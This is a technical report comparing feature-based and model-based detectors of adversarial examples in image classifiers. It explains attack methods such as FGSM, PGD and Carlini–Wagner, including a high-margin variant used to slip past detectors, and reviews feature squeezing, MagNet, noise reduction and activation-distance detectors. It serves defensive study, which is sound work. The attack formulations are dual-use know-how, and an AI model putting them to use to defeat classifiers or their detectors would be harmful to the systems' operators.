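# Feature-based and model-based detectors of adversarial examples, and how they cope with large perturbations

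## Adversarial examples, perturbation size and the two kinds of detector

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a neural network get it wrong. In the textbook case, a network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the network gives a different label. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term around 2014, but Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) point out in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* that researchers had already fooled spam filters with doctored e-mails in 2004. Most of the later work concerns image classification.

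One defence against adversarial examples is to make the network harder to fool, for instance by training it on them. Another is to leave the network unchanged and add a detector, a separate test that flags suspicious inputs. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argue in *Feature Squeezing* that detectors are useful because a drone that detects an attack can fly back to base, and the operator of an online service can identify clients who keep sending adversarial inputs.

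Researchers often divide detectors into feature-based detectors, which examine the input or where its internal activations lie, and model-based detectors, which examine how the network behaves on the input. A common claim is that feature-based detectors fail when the perturbation is large. Testing this claim requires knowing what "large" means and which detectors count as feature-based, and researchers disagree about both.

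### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, $x$, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The numbers the layers compute for an input are its activations. The last layer produces one number per class, called the class score or logit, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. A final function, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, scores of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck become roughly 88%, 12% and 1%. People read the highest of these as the classifier's confidence.

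Now write $f(x)$ for the classifier's answer. An adversarial example is an input $x + d$ for which

$$f(x + d) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|d\| \le \epsilon .$$

Here $d$ is the perturbation, the difference between the altered input and the original, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest size of $d$ that the attacker allows. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong answer, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. Researchers normally start from images that the classifier gets right, because the attack is meant to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The budget is a substitute for human judgement. If $d$ is small enough, a person would still see the same object, so the original label still applies.

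### Measuring a perturbation

The bars around $d$ denote a norm, a rule for turning a list of changes into one size. Three norms are in common use. The L0 norm counts how many values changed. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change.

Suppose two attackers alter a grey image of four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. The first shifts every pixel by 8, which gives L0 = 4, L2 = √(4 × 8²) = 16 and L-infinity = 8. The second shifts a single pixel by 16, which gives L0 = 1, L2 = 16 and L-infinity = 16. The two changes are the same size in L2, but an L-infinity budget of 8 permits only the first, and an L0 budget of one pixel permits only the second.

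The standard L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets an attacker change every colour value in an image by up to 8 of its 255 steps, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget is written as a fraction because software usually rescales colour values from 0–255 to 0–1. It is still a normal setting, and Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) used it in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* for all five of their attacks that take a budget.

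Other papers use quite different values. In its main comparison, *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.05 for one attack (about 13 steps) and 0.02 for another (about 5). *AdvCheck* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) goes up to 0.3, which is about 77 steps and nearly ten times the usual allowance. A detection rate measured at one of these budgets is a poor guide to the rate at another.

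The meaning of an L2 budget also depends on image size. If every colour value changes by the full 8/255, the L2 length of the perturbation is about 1.7 on a 32 × 32 colour image, the format of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, and about 12 on a 224 × 224 photograph.

Xu and colleagues measured each of their attacks in all three norms, using 100 CIFAR-10 images. A selection of the results:

| Attack | L-infinity | L2 | Share of pixels changed | Mean confidence | Seconds per image |
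|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.016 | 0.863 | 99.7% | 85% | 0.02 |
| BIM | 0.008 | 0.368 | 99.3% | 95% | 0.2 |
| DeepFool | 0.028 | 0.235 | 99.5% | 73% | 0.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 version | 0.034 | 0.288 | 76.8% | 98% | 10.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L0 version | 0.650 | 2.103 | 1.9% | 98% | 367 |

The term "large perturbation" means little without a specified norm. DeepFool's perturbation is almost twice as large as FGSM's in L-infinity but about a quarter of the size in L2. The L0 version of Carlini–Wagner changes at least one pixel by 65% of the full range but leaves 98% of the image untouched.

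### How attacks build their perturbations

The attacks in that table belong to different families, an attack family being a set of attacks that build perturbations by the same method.

The simplest family takes one gradient step. Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. An attacker holds the weights fixed and works out which way to move each input value so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the direction of that answer, up or down, and moves every value by the whole budget:

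$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $y$ the true label. This takes a fiftieth of a second and it is crude. The gradient describes the network only in the immediate neighbourhood of $x$, and FGSM then jumps a fixed distance on the strength of it.

Iterated gradient attacks repeat the FGSM step many times at a smaller size. The basic iterative method (BIM, also called I-FGSM) recomputes the gradient before each step and clips the result afterward to keep every value within $\epsilon$ of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same but starts at a random point within the budget, often with several restarts. Xu and colleagues found that FGSM fooled a handwritten-digit classifier on 46% of images and BIM fooled it on 91%, with the same maximum change per pixel, 0.302.

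Both of these families fix the budget and do as much damage as they can within it, whereas smallest-change attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works. For a linear classifier whose boundary between two classes is $w \cdot x + b = 0$, the shortest path from $x$ to the boundary is perpendicular to it and has length $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|$. A deep network's boundaries curve, so DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current point, steps to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the answer changes. It stops as soon as it crosses the real boundary, which explains the 73% confidence in the table.

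The Carlini–Wagner attack, usually shortened to CW, sets up the search as a minimisation. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, give the form

$$\min_d \; \|d\| + c \cdot g(x + d), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

in which $Z_i$ is the score of class $i$, $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants, and $c$ is a weight that the attack tunes by trial. While some other class still outscores $t$, $g$ is positive and the minimisation pushes $t$ upward. Once $t$ leads every other class by $\kappa$, the value of $g$ sits at $-\kappa$ and cannot fall further, and all that remains is to shrink $d$. The number $\kappa$ is the confidence margin: how far the attack pushes the wrong class's score above every other class's score. Krakover and colleagues ran DeepFool and CW with no $\epsilon$ at all,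 as their original designs have it.

All of these attacks need the network's gradients. A last family only queries the model and uses its outputs. The Square attack tries random coloured squares within a perturbation budget and keeps those that reduce the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The Boundary attack starts with a heavily altered image that already fools the classifier and moves it toward the original, checking at each step that it is still misclassified. ZOO estimates the gradient by slightly changing one input value at a time and observing the output. Test suites often mix families. AutoAttack, used in many recent evaluations, combines improved versions of PGD with other attacks.

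Attack families matter because some detectors learn from examples of attacks. An unseen attack is one absent from the detector's training data. It may still be closely related to an attack in that data, as PGD is to BIM, or it may build its perturbations in a completely different way, as Square does.

### Two things that "large" can mean

The attacker can set two separate parameters, the budget $\epsilon$ and the margin $\kappa$. Raising $\epsilon$ allows a bigger change to the pixels, while raising $\kappa$ requires a bigger lead for the wrong class, however much the pixels must change. Suppose an image scores 5 for cat and 3 for dog, and a CW attacker wants "dog". With $\kappa = 0$, the attack stops when the dog score matches or just passes the cat score. With $\kappa = 20$, it continues until dog leads by 20. The perturbation usually grows as a result, but the attacker doesn't set its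 size in advance. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe the high-$\kappa$ version as an attack used specifically to get past detectors.

An attack that changes an image less can leave the network more confident in its answer. On ImageNet photographs, Xu and colleagues recorded a largest change per pixel value of 0.008 for FGSM and 0.004 for BIM. BIM's perturbations were also a little less than half the size of FGSM's in L2, yet the network's mean confidence in its answer was 99.7% under BIM and 64% under FGSM.

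In *AdvCheck*, Chen and colleagues use "larger" more loosely when they write of "larger perturbations such as AUNA", an attack that adds uniform random noise until the classifier errs. They are comparing different attacks, not one attack at increasing budgets, and their printed settings do not obviously support the ranking. They list an L2 budget of 0.2 for AUNA and an L-infinity budget of 0.3 for PGD, which on a CIFAR-10 image permits an L2 length of up to about 17. Taken at face value, AUNA's budget is much smaller than PGD's. AUNA's noise also ignores the network's gradients, and a detector could fail on it for that reason rather than because of its size.

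### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that it flags. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful adversarial examples, since an altered image that the classifier still labels correctly is a failed attack. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

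The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random adversarial example scores as more suspicious than a random ordinary input, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Suppose three adversarial examples score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three ordinary images score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The adversarial example scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 89%. A threshold of 0.55 catches two of the three adversarial examples with no false alarms, while a threshold of 0.35 catches all three but also flags one of the three ordinary images.

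A detection rate can be very misleading without the false-positive rate. Chen and colleagues tested LID, a detector that scores how an input's activations sit among those of known data, on a small traffic-sign classifier. It flagged 91% of BIM examples, but also 49% of ordinary images.

When attacks are rare, even a modest false-positive rate can make most alarms false. Xu and colleagues reported detecting about 98% of adversarial examples on handwritten digits at a false-positive rate of about 5%. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a detector with those rates flags about fifty legitimate inputs for every attack it catches. This is a reason to care about performance at a low, fixed false-positive rate, which AUC obscures by averaging over all false-positive rates.

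Setting a detector's false-positive rate requires only clean images. Yun and colleagues score a few thousand of them and set the threshold so that about 5% exceed it. On fresh clean images, they measured a rate of 5.58%. The guarantee holds only while incoming clean images resemble the calibration set. When the clean data shifted severely, the old threshold flagged too many inputs, and recalibrating on the shifted images brought the rate back to around 5%.

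All of these measures also depend on what the attacker knows. Most published detection rates are for attackers who have full access to the classifier but don't know that a detector exists. A detector-aware attacker, who knows the detector and takes it into account (called an "adaptive attack" in the literature), is much harder to defend against.

### Where researchers draw the line between the two kinds

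The split into feature-based and model-based detectors used here comes from Chen and colleagues. They divide feature-based detectors into two branches. One processes the image, for instance by smoothing it or rounding its colours, and checks how the network's output changes. It includes feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues, and a later relative called adaptive noise reduction (ANR). The other branch measures distances between activations and includes LID. Model-based detectors examine the network's own behaviour, namely whether its output stays the same under small random changes to its weights, which neurons fire, and how steep its gradients are. The main example Chen and colleagues give is neural-network invariant checking (NIC).

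They write in their abstract that feature-based detectors "cannot handle adversarial examples with large perturbations" and need many specific adversarial examples to learn from. They also criticize model-based detectors for requiring too much computation.

In the body of the same paper, Chen and colleagues attribute the trouble with larger perturbations only to the image-processing branch. They criticize the distance branch for needing long computation and a lot of attack data. The abstract makes its sweeping claim by combining the two branches. Xu and colleagues had made nearly the opposite complaint in 2017, writing that an early distance detector could catch only adversarial examples far from the ordinary data, which would make small perturbations the hard case.

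*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides detectors differently, into "input-based" ones, which use only the image, and "model-based" ones, which use the attacked network's layers, gradients or outputs. By that definition LID should be model-based, and so should ENAD, which combines LID with another distance measure, but the paper classifies ENAD as input-based.

Researchers also disagree about which kind of detector copes worse with unseen attacks, partly because they classify detectors differently. Yang and colleagues write that model-based detectors remain vulnerable to unseen attacks and that input-based ones transfer better. Chen and colleagues instead criticize feature-based detectors for depending on known attacks.

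Yun and colleagues use four groups in place of two: input transformation, feature statistics, model behaviour, and a newer group that checks whether a separate, self-taught network sees an image and its altered copies alike. In their introduction they use yet another split, between detectors that compare an input with a stored reference set and detectors that look for invariants in the network's representations. Aldahdooh and colleagues sort first by whether a detector learns from adversarial examples, and only then by technique. The same three detectors land in quite different places:

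| Scheme | Feature squeezing | LID | NIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | learns without attacks; own class | learns from attacks; statistical | learns without attacks; network invariants |
| Chen and colleagues | feature-based | feature-based | model-based |
| Yun and colleagues | input transformation | feature statistics | model behaviour |

Chen and colleagues mark NIC in a table as needing adversarial examples, but their introduction describes it as learning from ordinary data only, which is also how Aldahdooh and colleagues list it.

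Researchers have still not agreed on how to classify detectors. Krakover and colleagues divide them into attack-specific methods, methods that use the classifier's internal representations, and methods that train a new model, but these classes overlap. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) lists detectors based on prediction confidence, input transformations, intermediate feature statistics and consistency across internal representations.

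Feature squeezing is hard to label as either feature-based or model-based. It runs the classifier on the original image and again on a simplified copy, and flags the image if the two outputs differ too much. Chen and colleagues call it feature-based because it works on the image, but its score is computed only from the network's outputs. Xu and colleagues, who proposed the method, classed it as "prediction inconsistency", alongside a clearly model-based test that randomly switches off parts of the network and checks whether the answers still agree.

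NIC is the opposite case. It reads activations, as the distance detectors do, yet Chen and colleagues and Yun and colleagues both group it with detectors based on model behaviour. *NIC* (2019) describes two checks. The first, which is clearly feature-based, tests whether the activation values in a layer resemble those that ordinary inputs produce. The second tests provenance, meaning which neurons in one layer activate which neurons in the next. An input can produce normal values in every layer and still connect them in an unusual way, which only a test of the computation would detect. *NeuroTrace* (2026) still uses this idea. It represents the whole computation for one input as a graph and looks for adversarial examples in the graph's structure.

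The rest of this report classifies detectors by what their scores measure. A feature-based detector scores properties of the input, or the position of the input's activations relative to those of known data. A model-based detector scores how the model computes or responds, for example to small changes in the input or the model. NIC fits both descriptions, but it counts as model-based here because of its provenance check.

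By the same rule, feature squeezing is model-based. But Chen and colleagues count it among the feature-based detectors that they say fail on large perturbations, so reclassifying it would make the feature-based group look better only by changing a label. A fair test of their claim therefore has to cover both kinds of detector in their feature-based group, named by design. Comparison detectors alter the input and compare the model's outputs, while distance detectors measure where activations lie.

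Detectors trained on known attacks can be feature-based or model-based, depending on their input. FeatureLens is feature-based because it trains a small classifier on 51 numbers computed from the image alone, such as edge density and the share of fine detail. AdvCheck trains one on the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to a single layer's activations, which makes it model-based.

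## Detectors that alter the input and compare the model's answers

Comparison detectors alter the input and check whether the classifier's answer changes. The alteration can be almost anything that leaves the picture recognisable, such as reducing the number of colours, blurring the image slightly or rotating it by a small angle. Most of these detectors need few or no adversarial examples to set up.

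These detectors work only if the alteration undoes the perturbation's effect and leaves the classifier's answer on ordinary images unchanged, two conditions that Xu and colleagues state for feature squeezing. Both are plausible. An attack computes its perturbation for exact pixel values in exact positions, so changing the values or the positions should disrupt it, while a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a mild blur. But the two conditions conflict, because a stronger alteration removes more of the perturbation and more of the image's content.

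### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues argue that images hold far more detail than a classifier needs and that the excess gives attackers more opportunities to construct adversarial examples. They use three "squeezers", operations that remove some of this detail so that many slightly different images become the same one.

The simplest squeezer reduces colour depth. An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, reducing them to $i$ bits means computing

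$$x_{\text{squeezed}} = \frac{\operatorname{round}\big(x \cdot (2^i - 1)\big)}{2^i - 1}.$$

At 5 bits there are 32 levels, spaced 1/31 (about 0.032) apart. A pixel with the value 0.484 sits on level 15. If an attacker raises it by 0.010, to 0.494, then 0.494 × 31 = 15.3, which rounds to 15, and the pixel returns to 0.484. If the attacker raises it by 0.031, about the standard budget of 8/255, to 0.515, then 0.515 × 31 = 15.97, which rounds to 16, so the pixel becomes 0.516 and the change survives.

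The effect of rounding also depends on the pixel's starting value. A pixel at 0.499 rounds down to level 15, but raising it by 0.010 takes it to 0.509, which rounds up to level 16, so here rounding turns a change of 0.010 into one of 0.032. If pixel values are spread evenly between levels, a shift of 0.010 moves about 31% of them to a new level. Rounding therefore removes the change from most pixels and roughly triples it on the rest, leaving a cruder pattern than the one the attack computed.

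This squeezer works especially well on handwritten digits because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Xu and colleagues reduced each MNIST pixel to a single bit, with a cutoff at 0.5, so a shift of 0.30 doesn't change the squeezed value of pixels below 0.20 or above 0.80. Their classifier got 0% of the L-infinity Carlini–Wagner digits right without the squeezer and 100% with it.

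Rounding does little against attacks that change a few pixels drastically, but median smoothing, the second squeezer, handles them better. It slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the window's median. Suppose a 2 × 2 window holds 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and a fourth pixel that the attacker has raised to 0.95. The two middle values are 0.21 and 0.22, and Xu and colleagues take the larger, so the output is 0.22. If the attacker had raised two of the four pixels to 0.95, the larger middle value would be 0.95 and the change would survive. On CIFAR-10, the classifier got none of the L0 Carlini–Wagner examples right after 5-bit rounding, but 85% to 88% after 2 × 2 median smoothing.

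The third squeezer, non-local means, searches a larger area (11 × 11 or 13 × 13 pixels) for similar small patches and replaces each one with the average of its matches. This cancels noise that averages to zero and keeps edges sharper than a simple blur would.

The detector then classifies the original and every squeezed copy, and computes

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_j \big\| g(x) - g(s_j(x)) \big\|_1 ,$$

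where $g(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, $s_j$ is the $j$-th squeezer, and the L1 norm adds up the absolute differences. The score runs from 0, when the outputs are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of one class before squeezing and certain of another after it. Say the classifier gives an image 90% dog, 8% cat and 2% truck, and gives the smoothed copy 12% dog, 85% cat and 3% truck. The score is 0.78 + 0.77 + 0.01 = 1.56.

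Taking the maximum means that one effective squeezer is enough, which is useful when the defender doesn't know which attack is coming. It also means that the squeezer that damages an ordinary image most decides that image's score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of ordinary images exceed it. Their best combinations gave these results, first published in 2017:

| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold (maximum 2) | Detection rate | False-positive rate on fresh images |
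|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour, 2 × 2 median | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The detection thresholds reflect how much squeezing changes the classifier's output on ordinary images. On digits, squeezing changed the output by less than 0.003 for 95% of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, it changed the output by more than 1.14, over half the possible maximum, for about 5% of ordinary images, so the detector flags an adversarial example only if squeezing changes the output by more than that.

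The averages also combine very different detection rates. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught 98% to 100% of the Carlini–Wagner examples but only 55% of BIM's and 21% of FGSM's. Xu and colleagues suspected that the larger perturbations of FGSM and BIM caused the lower rates. The reported rates are probably a little too high, because Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of squeezers and kept the one that did best against the attacks they were reporting on, although they set the threshold using only ordinary images.

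The short companion note *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tested a detector that used only 2 × 2 median smoothing, with a threshold tuned on adversarial and ordinary images together. On a test set that was half adversarial and half ordinary, the detector correctly classified 98.80% of images as adversarial or ordinary on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it caught 99.3% of adversarial examples and flagged 1.7% of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10 it caught 95.3% but flagged 20.3% of ordinary images. Xu and colleagues attributed this high false-alarm rate to their CIFAR-10 classifier, which got only 78.3% of ordinary images right and gave unstable answers on many of them.

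### MagNet

Xu and colleagues picked their squeezers by hand, whereas Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, learned the alteration from data. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, on ordinary images only. They assume that ordinary images fill only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel combinations, which they call the manifold. The autoencoder should copy images from that region well and everything else badly.

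MagNet's first detector measures the reconstruction error $\|x - ae(x)\|$, the distance between an image and the autoencoder's copy of it, and flags the image if that distance exceeds a threshold set on ordinary images. The detector is feature-based in the sense used here because it scores only how unusual the pixels are, without using the classifier.

The second detector compares the classifier's outputs for the image and for the autoencoder's copy. It measures how far apart the two sets of class probabilities are using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they separate. Meng and Chen found that when one class's score is far above the others, the softmax gives that class a probability of nearly 100%, so the two outputs look alike even if the lead has shrunk a lot. They therefore divide all the class scores by a number $T$, called the temperature,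 before applying the softmax.

Suppose there are two classes, and the wrong class's logit is higher by 20 on the original image and by 8 on the copy. Without dividing the logits by $T$, the wrong class has a probability above 99.9% on both. With $T = 10$, its probability is 88% on the original and 69% on the copy, a difference that a detector can use. Meng and Chen found that high temperatures work better on examples with a large confidence margin and low temperatures on examples with a small one, so on CIFAR-10 they used two of these detectors, with $T = 10$ and $T = 40$.

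In MagNet, an image that passes every detector goes through an autoencoder again, this time called the reformer, and the classifier labels the rebuilt copy. Each part of the defense deals with perturbations of a different size. Reconstruction error is for perturbations big enough to push an image far from ordinary ones, the divergence detector is for examples with a small reconstruction error, and the reformer repairs whatever is too slight to detect. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) likewise notes that reconstruction error alone works only if perturbations are large, and *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) assigns small perturbations to the reformer.

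Large perturbations are supposed to be the easy case for MagNet, but Chen and colleagues list it among the image-processing detectors that larger perturbations may defeat. In Meng and Chen's own tests on CIFAR-10, MagNet was weakest against medium-sized perturbations, where the reformer had begun to fail and the detectors did not yet catch enough examples to compensate.

MagNet's reported scores count a success whenever it either flags an adversarial example or classifies the rebuilt copy correctly, so they don't measure detection alone. MagNet scored above 99% on nine of ten attacks on MNIST and 92% on the L0 Carlini–Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10 it scored between 76% and 100%. Several of the MNIST attacks were weak. With FGSM at a budget of 0.005, the undefended classifier already got 96.8% of the altered digits right, so a score of 100% there is little evidence that MagNet works.

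Xu and colleagues compared MagNet and feature squeezing more fairly by holding both to the same false-positive rate. On MNIST, at a rate of 0.40%, MagNet's detectors caught 95.6% of successful adversarial examples and feature squeezing caught 78.8%. On CIFAR-10, at 1.28%, feature squeezing caught 61.9% and MagNet's detectors caught 50.5%. Feature squeezing's headline detection rates allowed 5% false positives. Under the stricter limits, its detection rate fell by about 19 points on MNIST and 23 on CIFAR-10.

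*On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) describes experiments in which MagNet was less effective against the EAD attack than against attacks that minimise the L2 norm of the perturbation, even though the attacker did not know MagNet was in use. EAD instead aims for a small L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the input.

MagNet also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, because the classifier labels rebuilt versions of them and MagNet rejects some of them. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen call the CIFAR-10 drop small, but it raises the error rate from 9.4% to 13.2%, which is about 40% more mistakes.

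### Adaptive noise reduction

Feature squeezing and MagNet apply one fixed treatment to every image in a dataset. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) argues that images differ in how much treatment they need and can tolerate. In the paper's example, fooling a classifier on a handwritten digit took a perturbation at least 50 times as strong as the one that worked on a colour photograph. A digit therefore needs heavier denoising than a photograph, and it also tolerates more because it is so simple.

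Their detector, adaptive noise reduction or ANR, judges simplicity by the image's entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels with brightness $i$. An image split evenly between two shades has an entropy of 1, and one that uses all 256 shades equally has an entropy of 8. Below 4, ANR reduces the image to two levels per colour value. Between 4 and 5 it uses four levels. Above 5 it uses six levels and also makes a blurred version of the result, then keeps, pixel by pixel, whichever of the two versions is closer to the original.

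The classifier labels the original and the denoised copy, and ANR flags the image if the labels differ. ANR uses no score or threshold, so it is easy to install, but the operator has no setting for trading detections against false alarms.

Liang and colleagues have good evidence that no single number of rounding levels works well for every dataset. Rounding to two levels caught 94% of FGSM examples on both MNIST and ImageNet, but only 58% of the ImageNet images it flagged were adversarial. With six levels, 91% of the flagged ImageNet images were adversarial, and the detector caught 85% of the adversarial examples. On MNIST, six levels caught only 7% of the adversarial examples.

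Across 21,673 adversarial examples made with FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks, ANR caught 95.0% and flagged 2.13% of ordinary images. Its settings were tuned only on FGSM examples, so the other two attacks test whether they transfer. The 2.13% understates the false-alarm rate on photographs, because most of the test images were digits. The FGSM and DeepFool tests on photographs produced 277 false alarms. If each test paired every adversarial example with one ordinary image, as the totals imply, that is 7.4% of the ordinary photographs, which showed only zebras, pandas and cabs.

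Liang and colleagues left out attacks such as the L0 version of Carlini–Wagner, writing that filtering can hardly remove such heavy changes without harming the picture's meaning. The review *Adversarial Examples* (2018) likewise concluded that their detector, ANR, suits only very small perturbations.

### Rotations and other transformations

The detectors described so far change pixel values but keep the pixels in place. Other detectors move the pixels. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) sorts transformations into these two groups. The first includes noise, smoothing, colour reduction and frequency filters, and the second includes translation, flipping, rotation, shearing and scaling.

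Even a tiny rotation of the input can help detect adversarial examples. *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019) reports that rotating images by half a degree changed the classifier's confidence in the correct label much more on adversarial examples than on clean ones. The detector's reported accuracy was 79.3% on adversarial images and 97% on clean images. At some angles the confidence changes for the two groups overlapped, and accuracy fell.

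A detector can also use many transformations instead of a single rotation. Tian, Yang and Cai built such a detector in 2018. According to Chen and colleagues, it applies 45 different transformations. Liu and colleagues explain that it passes the classifier's answers on the transformed copies to a second model, which decides whether the image is adversarial. They also cite its claimed accuracy of nearly 99% against Carlini–Wagner examples.

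### What ordinary images lose

When a comparison detector only raises alarms, the classifier still answers from the original image, so the price of the alteration shows up as false positives. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Feature-Filter*, measured this price for several alterations on CIFAR-10, against examples from the L2 Carlini–Wagner attack. Their own method, Feature-Filter, breaks the image into coarse and fine patterns (low and high frequencies), throws away the finest, and compares the labels before and after. A selection of their results:

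| Alteration | Adversarial examples flagged | Ordinary images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-Filter, keeping 90% of frequencies in each direction | 98.2% | 3.0% |
| Feature-Filter, keeping 50% in each direction | 96.2% | 34.0% |
| 5-bit colour | 85.8% | 1.2% |
| 3-bit colour | 93.9% | 7.3% |
| 1-bit colour | 89.2% | 54.9% |
| Median smoothing, 2 × 2 | 95.1% | 18.0% |
| Median smoothing, 4 × 4 | 89.8% | 56.1% |
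| Non-local means | 92.7% | 3.6% |
| Rotation by 10° | 93.3% | 14.5% |
| Rotation by 20° | 91.2% | 34.7% |

Heavier alteration always flags more ordinary images, but past a certain point it doesn't catch more adversarial ones. This is probably because the model sometimes puts a badly damaged image back in the attacker's class by accident, so its two answers agree. Feature-Filter's lead over the other methods is less secure than it looks in the table, because Liu and colleagues chose this attack for its nearly invisible perturbations, and they designed Feature-Filter for perturbations of that kind.

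The assumption that image content survives alteration can hold for people but fail for the classifier. Liu and colleagues asked 50 people to label filtered ImageNet photographs, and people still recognised 96.5% of them when the filter kept 60% of the frequencies in each direction. At the same setting, the detector flagged 10% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 21% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images because the classifier's label had changed. The classifier can rely on fine detail that people ignore, so the alteration has to preserve that detail too.

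Detection is least reliable on images that are already difficult to classify. Liang and colleagues show a picture of mixed fruit that their classifier labelled a pineapple with about 20% confidence. After denoising, the classifier labelled it a lemon, so ANR wrongly flagged the unaltered image as adversarial. Low confidence also led ANR to miss an altered picture of a pineapple, which the classifier labelled a sea anemone with about 20% confidence.

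A squeezer can be unusable if ordinary images lose too much when squeezed. In 2017 tests by Xu and colleagues, one-bit colour caught 90% of adversarial digits. But on CIFAR-10 it changed the classifier's answers on ordinary images so often that keeping false alarms near 5% required a threshold of 1.9997 out of 2, and it caught only 1.3% of adversarial images.

In 2022, Liu and colleagues tested transformations on ImageNet photographs against Carlini–Wagner, FGSM and BIM examples and found that no single one detects every attack. They then built AdvJudge, a small network that learns how to weigh the scores from nine transformations. It beat every individual transformation, but they needed adversarial examples from all three attacks to train it. AdvJudge therefore lacks an advantage of most simpler comparison detectors, which don't need attack data.

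## Detectors that measure distances between internal activations

Distance detectors examine the activations an image produces, without altering the image. The defender first runs known images through the classifier and records the activations in its layers. The detector then checks whether a new image's activations lie in the same region as those of ordinary images.

A classifier might label an altered photograph of a cat "dog" even though its pixels are almost identical to the original's. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) points out that the image's representation must shift from resembling a cat's to resembling a dog's at some layer between the input and the output. For example, two neurons in that layer might produce activations near (2, 8) for most cats and near (8, 2) for most dogs. The altered cat might produce (6, 5), which is closer to the dogs but unusual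 for either animal. The detectors below differ mainly in how they define "unusual".

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling the search radius doubles the length covered on a line, quadruples the area covered in a plane, and increases the volume covered in ordinary space eightfold. The growth rate therefore gives the dimension, $m = \ln(V_2/V_1) / \ln(r_2/r_1)$, where $V_i$ is the length, area or volume within radius $r_i$.

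Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, apply this to data by replacing volume with probability. If $F(r)$ is the chance that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of the input, then

$$\text{LID} = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r \, F'(r)}{F(r)} .$$

When $F(r)$ grows like $r^m$, this gives exactly $m$. Nobody knows $F$ for real activations, so the detector estimates the value from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the input's $k$ nearest neighbours:

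$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\left( \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)} \right)^{-1} .$$

With $k = 4$ and distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, dividing each distance by the largest gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, whose logarithms are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their average is −0.592, so the estimate is 1/0.592, or about 1.7. With distances of 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the logarithms are −0.288, −0.134, −0.051 and 0, the average is −0.118, and the estimate is about 8.5.

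A high estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality means that the input's neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance, as they do for a point outside the clusters of ordinary data. Only the ratios between the distances matter, so multiplying every distance by ten changes nothing. Adding 2 to each of the distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, however, raises the estimate from 1.7 to 3.1, because the nearest neighbour is then at 3 and the farthest is only twice as far away.

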